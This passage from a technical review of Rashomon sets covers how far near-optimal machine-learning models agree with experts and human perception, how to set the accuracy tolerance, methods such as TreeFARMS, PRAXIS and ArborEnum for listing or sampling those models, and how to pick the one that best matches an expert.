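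It is less clear how well the experts agreed with each other. Pairs of experts gave the same answer 62.5% of the time on average, but the study reports their kappa as 0.25 in one place and 0.58 in another. It also does not state how the researchers combined the four experts' answers before comparing them with the models. The figures near 90% must refer to some pooled answer, such as a majority vote, because averaging four separate comparisons could not produce figures that high. When experts split three to one, half of the six pairs agree, and the best possible answer matches three of the four experts. With 62.5% agreement between pairs, no model could match the average expert on more than about 81% of cases.

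One example suggests why the two models might differ. A car was slowing to turn right when another hit it from behind, "pushing it into the intersection". All four experts said that this crash was not intersection-related, because the impact came before the intersection. The BERT sentence model gave a 93% probability that it was. SHAP attributed 37% of that decision to the word "intersection" and 5% to "pushing it into". The Universal Sentence Encoder gave the experts' answer, and "pushing it into" accounted for 14% of its decision. Across all their decisions, location words accounted for 43% of the BERT model's attributions and 24% of the Universal Sentence Encoder's. This suggests that the models use the text differently, but it is weaker evidence that one of them is reliably closer to experts.

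### Models that differ from one another

Several other studies compare near-optimal models only with each other. For *Rashomon in the Streets*, researchers trained models to predict a car's action, such as steering left at low speed, from the positions and movements of the objects around it. They kept every model whose performance was at least 95% of the best. All 100 boosted-tree models qualified, with performance within 2% of one another. So did 32 of the 116 graph neural networks, which process all the objects in a scene together. For each scene, the researchers used SHAP to rank the features of the object that a model treated as the cause of the action.

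Kendall's W measures how far many rankings agree:

$$W=\frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of models, $n$ is the number of features, and $S$ is the sum of the squared distances between each feature's total rank across the models and the mean of these totals. Identical rankings give a W of 1, and unrelated rankings from 32 models give about 0.03. W averaged 0.32 for the boosted trees and 0.07 for the graph networks. Counting only the models that picked the object people had marked as relevant raised these averages to 0.40 and 0.14, though W also tends to rise with fewer models.

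Although no expert ranked the features, these numbers limit how well the models could agree with one on average. The average Spearman correlation between the models and any fixed ranking cannot exceed $\sqrt W$. If each ranking is centred on zero and scaled to length 1, the correlation between two rankings is their inner product, and W is the squared length of the models' average ranking. The average correlation with an expert's ranking could therefore be at most 0.57 for the boosted trees and 0.26 for the graph networks. A particular model might still match the expert closely, but one picked at random from the graph networks probably would not.

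Agreement on the most important features looks much better, with kappas of 0.6 to 0.9 for the boosted trees. However, the version of kappa the researchers cite assumes that two models would agree by chance half the time, which is far too low when only a few of the 42 features count as important. If a single top feature were chosen at random for each model, almost all the other features would still be labeled unimportant for both, and kappa would be about 0.91. The high kappas are therefore weak evidence of real agreement.

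Disagreement of this kind could be a continuous spread, or the models could fall into a few distinct groups. Groups would make an expert's job easier, since they could look at one model from each. Kaden, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Rashomon Sets for Determination of Stable and Plausible Model Explanations*, looked for such groups among very small neural networks. They trained 100 networks on each of three datasets, about diabetes, wheat seeds and adrenal tumours, and kept those with about average performance. They grouped these networks by the rank correlation between their feature importances and found two or three groups in each dataset.

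The groups depended on the measure of importance. One measure used Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, and the other used the network's weights directly. For the wheat seeds, the two measures had a rank correlation of only 0.53. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings, which is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they match only by chance, was 0.26 for diabetes, 0.09 for wheat seeds and 0.07 for adrenal tumours. An analyst who showed an expert one network from each group would therefore probably show different networks under each measure. Kaden and colleagues propose giving the groups to experts but did not consult any, so the word "plausible" in their title describes only an aim.

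Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, looked for groups among logistic regressions and random forests trained on breast-cancer data and on the COMPAS reoffending data. The method retrains a model many times on the same data and records the SHAP importances from each run as a vector $e_r$. It subtracts the average vector $\mu$ and scales the result to length 1:

$$\hat e_r=\frac{e_r-\mu}{\lVert e_r-\mu\rVert}$$

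A clustering algorithm then looks for groups and accepts them only if they are clearly separate. Entropy measures how evenly the runs divide among the groups, from 0 when all are in one group to 1 when the groups are equal in size. A 90–10 split between two groups gives 0.47. Bensmail reports that the explanations often formed distinct groups although all the models were highly accurate. Averaging the explanations could then describe a model that does not exist, such as one that relies equally on two features when half the models rely on one and half on the other.

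The scaling step, however, can create groups where there are none. Suppose that four models divide their importance between two features as (0.52, 0.48), (0.51, 0.49), (0.49, 0.51) and (0.48, 0.52). Subtracting the average, (0.50, 0.50), and scaling turns the first two models into (0.71, −0.71) and the last two into (−0.71, 0.71). The four similar models now form two separate groups, which split the nearly identical second and third models.

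This matters most for the logistic regressions. Retraining one with the same settings gives the same model, so all the variation came from changing the settings, such as the penalty that keeps the weights small. In a test on artificial data with uncorrelated features, Bensmail found a single group when this penalty was fixed and several when it varied. A gradual change in the importances could produce the same result after scaling. Bensmail argues that the groups are real because models with almost the same settings can belong to different groups, but the same is true in the four-model example. The study shows that explanations change with ordinary training choices, but showing that they fall into distinct groups would require repeating the clustering without the scaling.

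### Accurate models and the expectations of a field

Li and Barnard (2024), in *Diverse Explanations from Data-driven and Domain-driven Perspectives for Machine Learning Models*, give two cases in which accurate models can conflict with what people in a field need or expect. In the first, they trained four kinds of model to tell benign from malignant breast tumours, and all four had good overall accuracy. For one patient in the test data, a random forest and a boosted-tree model gave the wrong diagnosis, while a neural network and a support vector machine gave the right one. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the predictions around a single case, produced different explanations for the two correct models, so a doctor who asked for the reason behind the diagnosis would get a different answer from each.

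The second case concerns simulated nanoparticles of gold, platinum and palladium. A neural network, a random forest and a boosted-tree model performed about equally well but ranked the features differently. Four explanation methods also ranked the features of the same neural network differently, so some of the variation came from the methods. Li and Barnard describe five people who might use such a model, including a materials scientist who expects structural features to be essential and an engineer interested in features that can be controlled during production. A model that relies mainly on structural features could satisfy the scientist but be of little use to the engineer.

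Starting from a neural network with an average error of 0.03, Li and Barnard also found others with errors below 0.0315, a relative tolerance of 5%. Some of these relied more heavily on a structural feature associated with harder particles, so a person who expected that feature to matter could choose one of them with little loss of accuracy. But Li and Barnard wrote the five sets of expectations themselves and did not score any model against real experts, so the cases illustrate how accurate models can conflict with domain knowledge but do not establish how often this happens.

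### Human perception at equal accuracy

Vision studies often have better data on human judgement, because many people, though usually not specialists, have answered the same questions about the same images. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 models with ten people who had identified objects from their black silhouettes. The test had 80 images and 16 possible answers, such as "bear" or "bicycle".

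Their main score, error consistency, measures whether a model fails on the same images as people. It is a form of kappa that compares whether answers are right or wrong, not the answers themselves. If $m_i$ is 1 when the model is right about image $i$ and 0 when it is wrong, and $p_i$ is the share of people who were right, then

$$\kappa=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m,p)}{1-c},\qquad c=\bar m\,\bar p+(1-\bar m)(1-\bar p)$$

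where $\bar m$ and $\bar p$ are the average accuracies of the model and the people, and $c$ is the agreement expected by chance. Two models with the same accuracy have the same $c$, so any difference in their scores comes entirely from which images they got wrong.

Athreya and Malladi did not hold accuracy fixed, but some of their models happened to have exactly the same accuracy:

| Images correct | Model | Error consistency | Share matching the most common human answer |
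|---|---|---|---|
| 61 of 80 | ViT-B/16 | 0.218 | 66% |
| 61 of 80 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.471 | 71% |
| 61 of 80 | GPT-5.5 | 0.510 | 80% |
| 65 of 80 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.329 | 69% |
| 65 of 80 | GPT-5.2 | 0.460 | 78% |
| 66 of 80 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.319 | 71% |
| 66 of 80 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.431 | 80% |

The average error consistency between two people was 0.489, so the models with 61 correct answers range from less than half that value to slightly above it. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that agreement with people can vary at a fixed accuracy. Part of the largest gap may come from how the models answered. The researchers obtained answers from ViT-B/16, an image classifier, by comparing its internal numbers with an average for each kind of object, while the other models in the table answered in words. Among those other models, the gaps at equal accuracy are smaller,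 between 0.04 and 0.13, and 80 images are too few to measure them precisely.

A model that matched people on silhouettes did not necessarily match them on other tasks. Athreya and Malladi also tested which of three colours or three objects a model would pick as the odd one out, and how many colours it could count in a chart. The rank correlations between models' scores on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. An analyst who wants a model that agrees with people therefore has to measure agreement on the task the model will perform.

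### Whether accuracy trades off against agreement

Bhagat and colleagues conclude that accuracy and expert agreement are inversely related. Among their four trained models with accuracies between 81% and 83%, the more accurate a model is, the lower its kappa. But three of those four use BERT and gave the same answers as each other 96% to 98% of the time, so they are close to being one model counted three times. Among the general-purpose language models, however, the two more accurate ones also have the two higher kappas.

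As a group, the language models were less accurate than the four trained models but agreed more with the experts. This may be because their prompt told them to consider only where the crash happened and to ignore movement before or after it, which is close to the rule one expert gave for the car pushed into the intersection. The trained models learned from the officers' codes instead.

A conflict between the codes and the experts can by itself produce a trade-off between accuracy and agreement. When there are only two possible answers, a model that matches the code on a disputed case must contradict the expert, so it gains accuracy and loses agreement. On undisputed cases, accuracy and agreement rise together. The experts' majority vote, excluding ties, differed from the code for 39% of the crash descriptions. The trade-off may therefore reflect the labels more than a general conflict between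 predicting well and reasoning like an expert. Having experts correct the labels and then measuring accuracy again would help check this.

In the silhouette study, by contrast, more accurate models tended to make somewhat more human-like errors, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and error consistency across all 45 models. The title *More Accurate, Less Human* fits particular models better than this overall trend. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the human observers, 30 fell short of the human level of error consistency and four reached it. Error consistency also has to fall near perfect accuracy, because a model that gets every image right makes no errors that people could share and so scores 0.

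Training can also affect agreement through its objective, the quantity that the computer tries to improve. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained 11 networks with the same design and data but different mixtures of two objectives. The discriminative one rewards a network for giving the right label, and the generative one rewards it for learning which images are likely to occur. With $L_D$ and $L_G$ as the two objectives, each network maximised

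$$L=(1-\alpha)L_D+\alpha\,c\,L_G$$

where $c$ keeps the two on a similar scale and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

In one test, Chang Ortega and colleagues used computer-generated surfaces whose shape and lighting varied, so that only the way a surface reflected light reliably indicated its gloss. The networks' gloss judgements correlated best with people's when training mixed the discriminative and generative objectives evenly ($\alpha=0.5$). The purely discriminative network matched people less well than this mixture but better than the purely generative network. An earlier study had found that a generative network matched people better than a discriminative one, but those two networks also differed in design. Chang Ortega and colleagues removed the design difference but did not hold accuracy fixed. Their result shows that the choice of objective can change agreement with people,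 but not that agreement differs between equally accurate networks or that greater agreement lowers accuracy.

They found the best match at an intermediate mixture in all six of their tests of human perception, with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.8. But nine of the 11 settings are intermediate, so even if the mixture made no difference, the best match would fall at an intermediate setting in all six tests about 30% of the time by chance, assuming the tests are independent. Training several networks at each setting would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

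## Building the set of near-optimal models

An expert can choose only among models that somebody has built. The analyst therefore has to decide how much worse than the best model a candidate may be, and choose a method for finding models within that margin. Both decisions limit which models the expert sees.

### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance should reflect how well the test data can tell two models apart. Suppose an analyst tests two models on the same 1,000 cases, and on 60 of them exactly one model is right. On the other 940 both are right or both are wrong, so those cases cannot show which is better. If the models are equally good, each of the 60 is like a coin toss. With $d$ as the share of such cases and $n$ as the size of the test set, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

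$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.06}{1000}}\approx 0.0077,$$

or 0.8 percentage points. A gap has to reach about twice that, roughly 1.5 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If one model scores 88% and the other 87%, a tolerance of half a point would exclude the second without good evidence that it is worse. Four times as many test cases would halve the standard error.

McNemar's test uses the same reasoning, since it counts only the cases on which one model is right and the other wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) applied it to see how many of 49 alternative models were statistically indistinguishable from the one selected by an ordinary search over settings. The paper set its tolerance by a cruder rule, taking the smallest gap at which the two models' separate 95% confidence intervals stop overlapping. With an error rate near 10% and 1,000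 test cases, that gap is about 4 points. It is much larger than 1.5 because separate intervals don't account for both models being tested on the same cases, and the paper acknowledges that its rule can miss real differences. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) suggests setting the limit at the upper end of a confidence interval around the lowest observed loss, which would allow about 1.9 points in the same example.

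A tolerance that is too tight excludes more good models when the reference model is the top scorer of many. Suppose 50 models are equally good and each pair differs in correctness on 6% of the 1,000 cases. Luck alone would put the top scorer about 1.2 percentage points above the average. A tolerance of half a point below that score would then discard most of the other 49, perhaps including the one an expert would have preferred. Scoring the top model again on fresh cases removes the advantage it gained by luck.

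When the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is too loose, most models in the set are noticeably worse than the best. For a model with $k$ adjustable weights and a smooth loss, the loss near the best model rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. The Rashomon set is then approximately an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{k/2}$, so the share of models whose loss exceeds the best by less than half the tolerance is $(1/2)^{k/2}$. This share is one half with two weights, but less than one in 1,000 with 20. With many weights, a randomly drawn model will therefore usually be worse than the best by almost the whole tolerance. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives a similar warning to companies that sample models at random in search of a less discriminatory one. It advises them to set the highest tolerance at which they would still be comfortable with a model that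 uses all of it.

In experiments, an intermediate tolerance has worked best, though the best value varied. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) uses near-optimal models as a committee to help decide which cases people should label next. In one example, test accuracy rose until the tolerance reached 0.016 and then fell. This figure does not carry over directly to an expert choosing a single model, because every poor model weakens a committee, whereas a poor model harms the expert's result only if the expert picks it. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026), which selects forecasting models by how useful they are for decisions, found results within 5% of the peak at any tolerance from 0.02 to 0.15, so the exact value mattered little within that range.

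Statistics alone cannot determine how much accuracy a user can give up. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends a tolerance small enough that the extra loss has little practical effect, but otherwise as large as possible, to leave more models to choose from. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) mentions both practical acceptability and whether the data can distinguish the models. These two criteria can conflict. If a hospital could accept a loss of one percentage point but its test can detect only gaps of at least 1.5 points, some models that pass may be worse than the hospital would accept. If two models disagree on 6% of cases, about 2,300 test cases would bring the detectable gap down to one point. If the hospital could instead accept a loss of three points, models between 1.5 and three points behind are measurably worse, and choosing one means giving up accuracy for some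 other benefit.

A sensible procedure is to start with a small tolerance and widen it only if the set contains no acceptable model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* tried absolute tolerances from 0.01 to 0.05 while looking for models whose error rates differed less between groups of prisoners. A tolerance of 0.01 was enough to reduce the largest gap to about five points on the test data.

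### Retraining with new seeds, samples and settings

The easiest way to obtain several models is to rerun the existing training program with a different random seed, sample of cases, list of features or group of settings. The analyst tests each model on the same held-out cases and keeps the models within the tolerance. This works for any model class, and producing 100 models takes about 100 training runs.

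But training searches for the best model, so its results tend to cluster. In the earlier two-feature example, the best weight $t$ on $x_2$ is 0, but a 5% tolerance admits any $t$ between −0.71 and 0.71. Fitting the model to fresh samples of 10,000 cases gives estimates of $t$ with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so nearly all of them would lie between −0.06 and 0.06, less than a tenth of the admissible range. The analyst would conclude that near-optimal models barely differ in their use of $x_2$, even though some use it heavily in either direction.

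Changing only the seed can have even less effect. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) used a trained network to label microscope images of tissue from several hospitals as tumour or normal. They kept the network's image-processing layers fixed and retrained only the final linear classifier. Accuracy on images from new hospitals was 68.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across seeds. Earlier researchers who retrained the whole network found wide variation on the same benchmark, so a spread close to zero may just mean that the part being retrained has a single best solution.

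Resampling the training cases also works poorly for decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests on its features. A bootstrap sample draws as many cases as the original dataset contains, with replacement, so it leaves out about 37% of the original cases. The best tree for such a sample may not be near-optimal for the full data. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated training on bootstrap samples with a direct search that had the same running time. On four large datasets, the repeated training found none or only a small fraction of the estimated Rashomon set.

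More runs can reveal only the kinds of model that the training program sometimes returns. If 1% of runs produce a certain kind, 100 runs have a 37% chance of missing it, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Retraining can still produce varied models. The recidivism study used a solver that searches for scoring systems with small whole-number weights, and each run kept at most ten models. Ten seeds together gave 78 models within a tolerance of 0.01. Their weights varied considerably, yet two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people. Switching between models would therefore change the stated reasons for a score more often than the decision. All 78 also had to satisfy monotonicity constraints and have similar error rates across groups, which may partly explain why they agreed so often. The solver could not prove within four hours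 per seed that it had found the best model, so the tolerance was measured from an approximate optimum.

### Listing every good decision tree

For small decision trees, a computer can sometimes find the whole set. The difficulty is the number of possible trees: with only 20 yes-or-no features and up to four questions in a row, Heile and colleagues put it at about $8.4\times10^{18}$. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, presented the first method that lists every near-optimal tree without examining all the others. Their program, TreeFARMS, scores a tree $T$ by

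$$\text{cost}(T)=\text{share of training cases it gets wrong}+\lambda\times\text{number of leaves},$$

where a leaf is an end point that gives a prediction, and the penalty $\lambda$ favours small trees.

Because of the leaf penalty, the tolerance limits a combination of error and number of leaves. Suppose $\lambda=0.02$ and the best tree has five leaves and an error of 10%, so its objective value is 0.20. A relative tolerance of 3% admits any tree with an objective value up to 0.206. This allows an error of up to 12.6% for a tree with four leaves, 10.6% for one with five, and 8.6% for one with six. An analyst who wants a limit on accuracy alone therefore has to measure the accuracy of each listed tree separately, preferably on held-out cases.

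TreeFARMS first finds the lowest possible cost and adds the tolerance to get the threshold. It then builds trees piece by piece. For each unfinished tree, it calculates a minimum cost by adding the errors in the finished leaves to the penalty for all the leaves so far. If a tree has four leaves and the finished ones misclassify 13% of all cases, its cost will be at least $0.13+0.08=0.21$, however the tree is completed. This exceeds the threshold of 0.206, so the program drops that tree and every tree that could grow from it. Cases with identical features but different outcomes raise the minimum further, because no tree can classify them all correctly.

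The program drops a partial tree only when no completion of it could qualify, so it finds every qualifying tree in its class. It saves memory by storing each shared branch only once. The set can still contain about $10^{12}$ trees, as it does for the COMPAS reoffending data with $\lambda=0.005$ and a tolerance of 15%. An analyst can draw trees uniformly at random from the stored set, so the sample is not biased toward the trees that a training algorithm tends to produce.

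#### PRAXIS

The lower limit that TreeFARMS uses is often too optimistic to rule out much, so the program spends time and memory on branches that lead nowhere. PRAXIS, the program that Heile and colleagues developed, replaces this limit with the cost of a real tree that it can build quickly. It counts cost in errors, with a fixed number added for each leaf. At each point in the search it does the following:

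1. It adds a leaf if stopping there would keep the total cost within the budget, which is the best cost found plus the tolerance.
2. For each feature, it splits the cases into two groups and quickly builds a good tree for each group. If the two costs together exceed the budget, it drops the split.
3. For each remaining split, it searches one side using the budget minus the quick tree's cost on the other side. When it finds a cheaper tree on one side, it gives the saving to the other side and searches again.

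Suppose the limit on a tree's objective value is 103. A split on age leads to quick trees with values of 60 and 42, a total of 102, so PRAXIS keeps the split and searches the left side for trees with values up to 61. If it finds one with a value of 58, the right side may have a value up to 45. A split on income gives quick trees with values of 62 and 43, a total of 105, so PRAXIS drops it. Better trees with values of 60 and 42 may exist for that split, in which case PRAXIS misses trees that belong in the set.

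In its developers' tests, PRAXIS was much faster than earlier programs. The tests used trees with up to five questions in a row, a 3% tolerance and $\lambda=0.02$. On COMPAS, PRAXIS took 0.09 seconds and TreeFARMS took 65 seconds. On a dataset of 5,000 customers with 472 yes-or-no features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, while SORTeD, another exact method, took about 34 hours. TreeFARMS did not finish within 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory. On 11 million simulated particle collisions, only PRAXIS finished, in 40 minutes. The running time grows in proportion to the number of near-optimal trees, so a loose tolerance can still make the search slow.

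Recall is the share of the true set of near-optimal models that a method finds. Across 22 datasets, the average recall of PRAXIS was never below 98% and was often 100%. But researchers can measure recall only where an exact method also finishes, so this test leaves out the hardest datasets. The trees that PRAXIS misses may also share a first question, because if it wrongly rules out a feature there, it loses every tree that begins with that feature. An expert who expects that feature to come first would then find no such tree.

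#### ArborEnum

TreeFARMS and PRAXIS both need yes-or-no features, so the analyst first has to turn measurements such as temperature into questions such as "above 37.5°C?". If the analyst includes only a few cutoffs per measurement, the list may leave out one used in the tree a doctor would prefer, making that tree impossible to build. Including every possible cutoff can create a very large number of features, such as 27,237 for one dataset of census records.

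*ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by using the order of the cutoffs. Moving a cutoff so that $m$ cases change sides can change the lowest achievable cost by at most $m$. Suppose the budget is 103 and the best trees after a split at age 50 cost 115, which is 12 over. Any cutoff with fewer than 12 patients between it and age 50 must also be over budget, so the program can skip it without building a tree.

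When ArborEnum uses the true lowest cost in this comparison, it lists the set exactly. On bicycle-rental data it took 23 minutes, while SORTeD, the only other exact method to finish, took 24 hours. Exact listing is still slow on larger problems. It took almost six hours on a bank's marketing records and did not finish within 100 hours on a dataset of credit-card customers. A version that uses quick trees instead took six seconds on the bank records and 66 seconds on the credit-card data.

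The quick version had an average recall of at least 94.5% on each of 20 datasets at three leaf penalties. Where the exact search did not finish, recall was measured against the best method that did, so the figure may overstate how complete the set is. Raising the tolerance often recovers missing trees, because the search then drops fewer splits by mistake. An analyst can then discard the trees outside the intended tolerance. On the dataset with the lowest recall, raising the tolerance from 3% to 3.75% recovered every missing tree within the original 3%. This wider search took 331 seconds in total, compared with about 27 hours for the exact search.

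ArborEnum can also begin with a few cutoffs and add more while time allows. In these tests, the important features usually appeared early. The number of cases on which the trees gave conflicting predictions took longer to settle, and the number of trees took longest. Stopping early may therefore be enough to learn which features good trees use, but not how much their predictions differ.

A complete list covers only one class of model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that single trees rarely compete with random forests or boosted trees on complex tasks. If the best small tree is 80% accurate and a boosted model reaches 84%, a tree within one point of the best tree may be five points behind the boosted model. Simple models are not always worse, though. In the recidivism study, scoring systems with whole-number weights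 were 64.6% accurate on the test data, compared with 63.6% for boosted trees. One strong flexible model is therefore worth training as a benchmark before a list of trees is treated as the full range of good options.

### Sampling around a reference model

Most other classes have infinitely many members, so no program can list them all. The analyst can instead start from one good model and look for others nearby. For linear regression with squared error, the set is exactly an ellipsoid around the best weights, and for logistic regression an ellipsoid is a useful approximation. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) draws weights at random from such an ellipsoid and keeps those within the tolerance. If every draw is within the tolerance, the ellipsoid is too small to cover the whole set. If it is 20% too wide in each of ten directions, only about 16% of draws are within the tolerance, so this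 approach becomes wasteful with many weights. Generalized additive models allow a similar approximation, which is useful because experts can read their curves directly.

Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, extend the idea to any trained model, even one whose inner workings the analyst cannot see. They keep the reference model $f$ fixed and transform its inputs with a mask $m$, so that each mask gives a new model,

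$$f_m(x)=f(m(x)).$$

The new model belongs to the set if its loss is within the tolerance of the reference model's. Testing a mask requires only new predictions from an existing model, without retraining.

In the two-feature example, suppose the reference model is $0.3x_1+0.7x_2$ and the mask multiplies each feature by a number. Multiplying $x_1$ by 5.67 and $x_2$ by −1 gives $1.7x_1-0.7x_2$, which is near the opposite end of the range. But if the reference model is $x_1$ alone, no such mask can make it use $x_2$, because $x_2$ has a weight of zero and its contribution stays zero whatever it is multiplied by. Masks that mix features could do so, but they are harder to search and to explain. An analyst who uses simple masks should therefore start from several reference models that use different features.

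The accuracy cutoff also depends on the reference model. If the reference model has an error of 11% and the best possible model has an error of 10%, a relative tolerance of 5% admits models with errors up to 11.55%, which is 15.5% worse than the best. The resulting set contains every model within 5% of the best, as Li and colleagues point out, but it also contains models that are not near-optimal.

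To find suitable masks, they use the $\varepsilon$-subgradient, an extension of the ordinary slope of a function. A vector $g$ is an $\varepsilon$-subgradient of the loss $L$ at a point $w$ if, for every other point $v$,

$$L(v)\ge L(w)+g\cdot(v-w)-\varepsilon .$$

When $g = 0$ is an $\varepsilon$-subgradient of $L$ at $w$, $L(w)\le L(v)+\varepsilon$ for every $v$, so $w$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is the whole region of such points, whereas an ordinary slope of zero marks only the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss.

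A later version appeared in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, AISTATS 2026). In tests on an artificial problem and five real datasets, the sampled models gave a range of explanations as wide as that from TreeFARMS or wider, with up to about 100 times fewer models. This helps an expert who has time to look at only a few models. A wide range does not show that the sample is complete, since a few extreme models can produce it while leaving out most of what lies between them.

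The sampler treats models with the same feature attributions as redundant and tries to avoid them. Whether they are redundant depends on the attribution method. Permutation importance, for example, does not record the direction of an effect, so two models that use a feature in opposite ways can look redundant. If the expert expects an effect to have a particular direction, the sampler needs an attribution method that records the sign.

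### Training models to differ on purpose

The methods so far look for near-optimal models and leave their variety to chance or to later filtering. Teney and colleagues instead train several neural networks together and penalise them for using the same features. For each training case, they calculate a network's input gradient, a list of numbers that says how much its score would change with a small change in each input. Two networks that respond to the same inputs have gradients pointing along the same line. If the gradients are perpendicular, a small change that affects one network most has no effect on the other. For $M$ networks, the training loss on each case is

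$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} L_{\text{pred}}(f_i)+\frac{\lambda_1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos^2(\nabla f_i,\nabla f_j)+\frac{\lambda_2}{M}\sum_i\lVert P(\nabla f_i)-\nabla f_i\rVert^2 .$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions and the second penalises similar gradients. With images, networks can easily make their gradients perpendicular by reacting to different isolated pixels, which no natural change in the picture would affect separately. The third term discourages this by penalising the part of each gradient that lies outside the kinds of variation found in real images. $P$ projects the gradient onto those kinds of variation, which the researchers learn from unlabelled examples.

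In the two-feature example, the gradient is the pair of weights. The models at the two ends of the 5% range have weights of about (0.29, 0.71) and (1.71, −0.71), and these pairs are exactly perpendicular. A penalty on similar gradients pushes models towards the ends of the range, while ordinary retraining on a large sample produces models near the middle.

Teney and colleagues first tested the method on images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a vehicle, a piece of clothing and a house number. In training, all four tiles agreed with the label, so a network could use any of them. In each of four tests, only one tile remained informative. An ordinary network scored 99.8% when that tile was the handwritten digit and about 50%, no better than guessing, when it was any of the others. With eight networks trained to differ and then fine-tuned, the best network for each tile averaged 84.8%,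 compared with 85.5% for networks trained directly on data like each test's. When the researchers used only the penalty on similar gradients, the average was just 71.9%, even with 1,024 networks.

On the tissue images, a simpler version of the method was applied to the final linear classifier. The best of 12 classifiers averaged 81.6% accuracy at new hospitals, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. Both used the same image-processing layers, so those layers already contained useful information that ordinary training did not use.

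Both results hold only if someone can pick the best model. Accuracy at the original hospitals did not identify it, and the classifier that did best at one group of new hospitals was usually not the best at another. Ranking the models with labels for 1% of the images from the target hospital, fewer than 1,000, gave almost the same order as ranking them with the full set. Teney and colleagues also suggest that experts could inspect the features each model uses, but they did not test this.

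The networks can share batches of data and run in parallel, so training time grows more slowly than the number of networks, though memory use grows in proportion to it. The method can produce only a limited number of distinct models. On the tile images, it worked well with four to 24 networks but broke down with more. That limit is close to the researchers' estimate that the images vary in 24 independent ways. Some networks may fail to reach a low loss because no accurate model also has a low penalty, so the analyst has to check each one against the tolerance. The analyst can use the networks that pass to see how different good models can be, but not to estimate how common each kind is.

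### Choosing a method

| Method | Model class | Completeness | Cost | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Any | Unknown, often clustered | One training run per model | Models that training rarely or never returns |
| TreeFARMS | Small trees, yes-or-no features | Complete | Often runs out of memory | Trees with other cutoffs |
| PRAXIS | Small trees, yes-or-no features | At least 98% on average where checked | Usually seconds or minutes | Trees behind a wrongly dropped split |
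| ArborEnum, exact | Small trees, any cutoff | Complete | Minutes to days, or does not finish | Nothing within the class |
| ArborEnum, quick | Small trees, any cutoff | At least 94.5% on average where checked | Seconds or minutes | Trees behind a wrongly dropped split |
| Ellipsoid sampling | Linear and logistic models | Good with few weights | Low, but rises with the number of weights | Parts of the set outside the ellipsoid |
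| Masks and subgradients | Any | Unknown | New predictions, no retraining | Features that the reference model ignores |
| Training to differ | Neural networks | A few contrasting models | Several networks at once | Models between the extremes |

For a table of records with up to a few hundred features, listing trees is a good place to start because, if no small tree meets an expert's expectation, the analyst can say so with some confidence. The sampling and retraining methods cannot support such a negative conclusion for a large model. Even if 100 retrained networks all use surgical ink to recognise skin cancer, a network that ignores the ink may still exist within the tolerance.

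An analyst can partly check whether one method has covered the main possibilities by using a second. For example, after retraining a network 50 times, the analyst can train ten more networks to differ from those, and see whether any within the tolerance use a feature in a way that none of the 50 did. If so, the first collection was too narrow. If not, it more likely covered the main possibilities, but both methods may have missed the same models, particularly if they used the same architecture and data.

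## Searching the set for the model that best matches an expert

With a set of near-optimal models and a score for agreement with an expert, choosing a model becomes a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\max_{f\in F}\ A(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(f)\le L^*+\varepsilon$$

where $A(f)$ is the agreement score of model $f$ and the limit on the loss is the one that defines the Rashomon set. A model outside the tolerance cannot win, however well it agrees with the expert. Inside the tolerance, accuracy no longer counts. An analyst could instead subtract some multiple of the loss from the agreement score and maximise the difference. That would require a decision about how much agreement one point of error is worth, and a very agreeable model could then make up for poor accuracy.

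### Filtering and ranking a list

If the analyst has a list of models, the problem needs no special algorithm. The analyst discards the models outside the tolerance, scores the rest for agreement and takes the highest. Here is an invented example with five models, where agreement is Spearman's correlation between the model's ranking of the features and the expert's:

| Model | Error | Agreement |
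|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0% | 0.30 |
| B | 10.3% | 0.55 |
| C | 10.8% | 0.50 |
| D | 11.5% | 0.80 |
| E | 13.0% | 0.95 |

With an absolute tolerance of 0.2 percentage points, only A qualifies. B is the best match to the expert at 0.5 points, and still is at 1 point, when C also qualifies. The best match is D at 2 points and E at 3 points. C is never the best match because B is both more accurate and closer to the expert.

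Going from A to B adds 0.3 points of error and raises the correlation by 0.25. Going from B to D raises it by the same amount but adds 1.2 points of error, and going from D to E adds another 1.5 points for a gain of only 0.15. If the test set can detect only gaps of about 1.5 points or more, as in the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the data cannot clearly separate A from B, while E is measurably worse. The analyst should set the tolerance before seeing the agreement scores, because anyone who sets it afterwards can make A, B, D or E the winner. This allows X-hacking, which means searching for a model whose explanation supports a conclusion chosen in advance.

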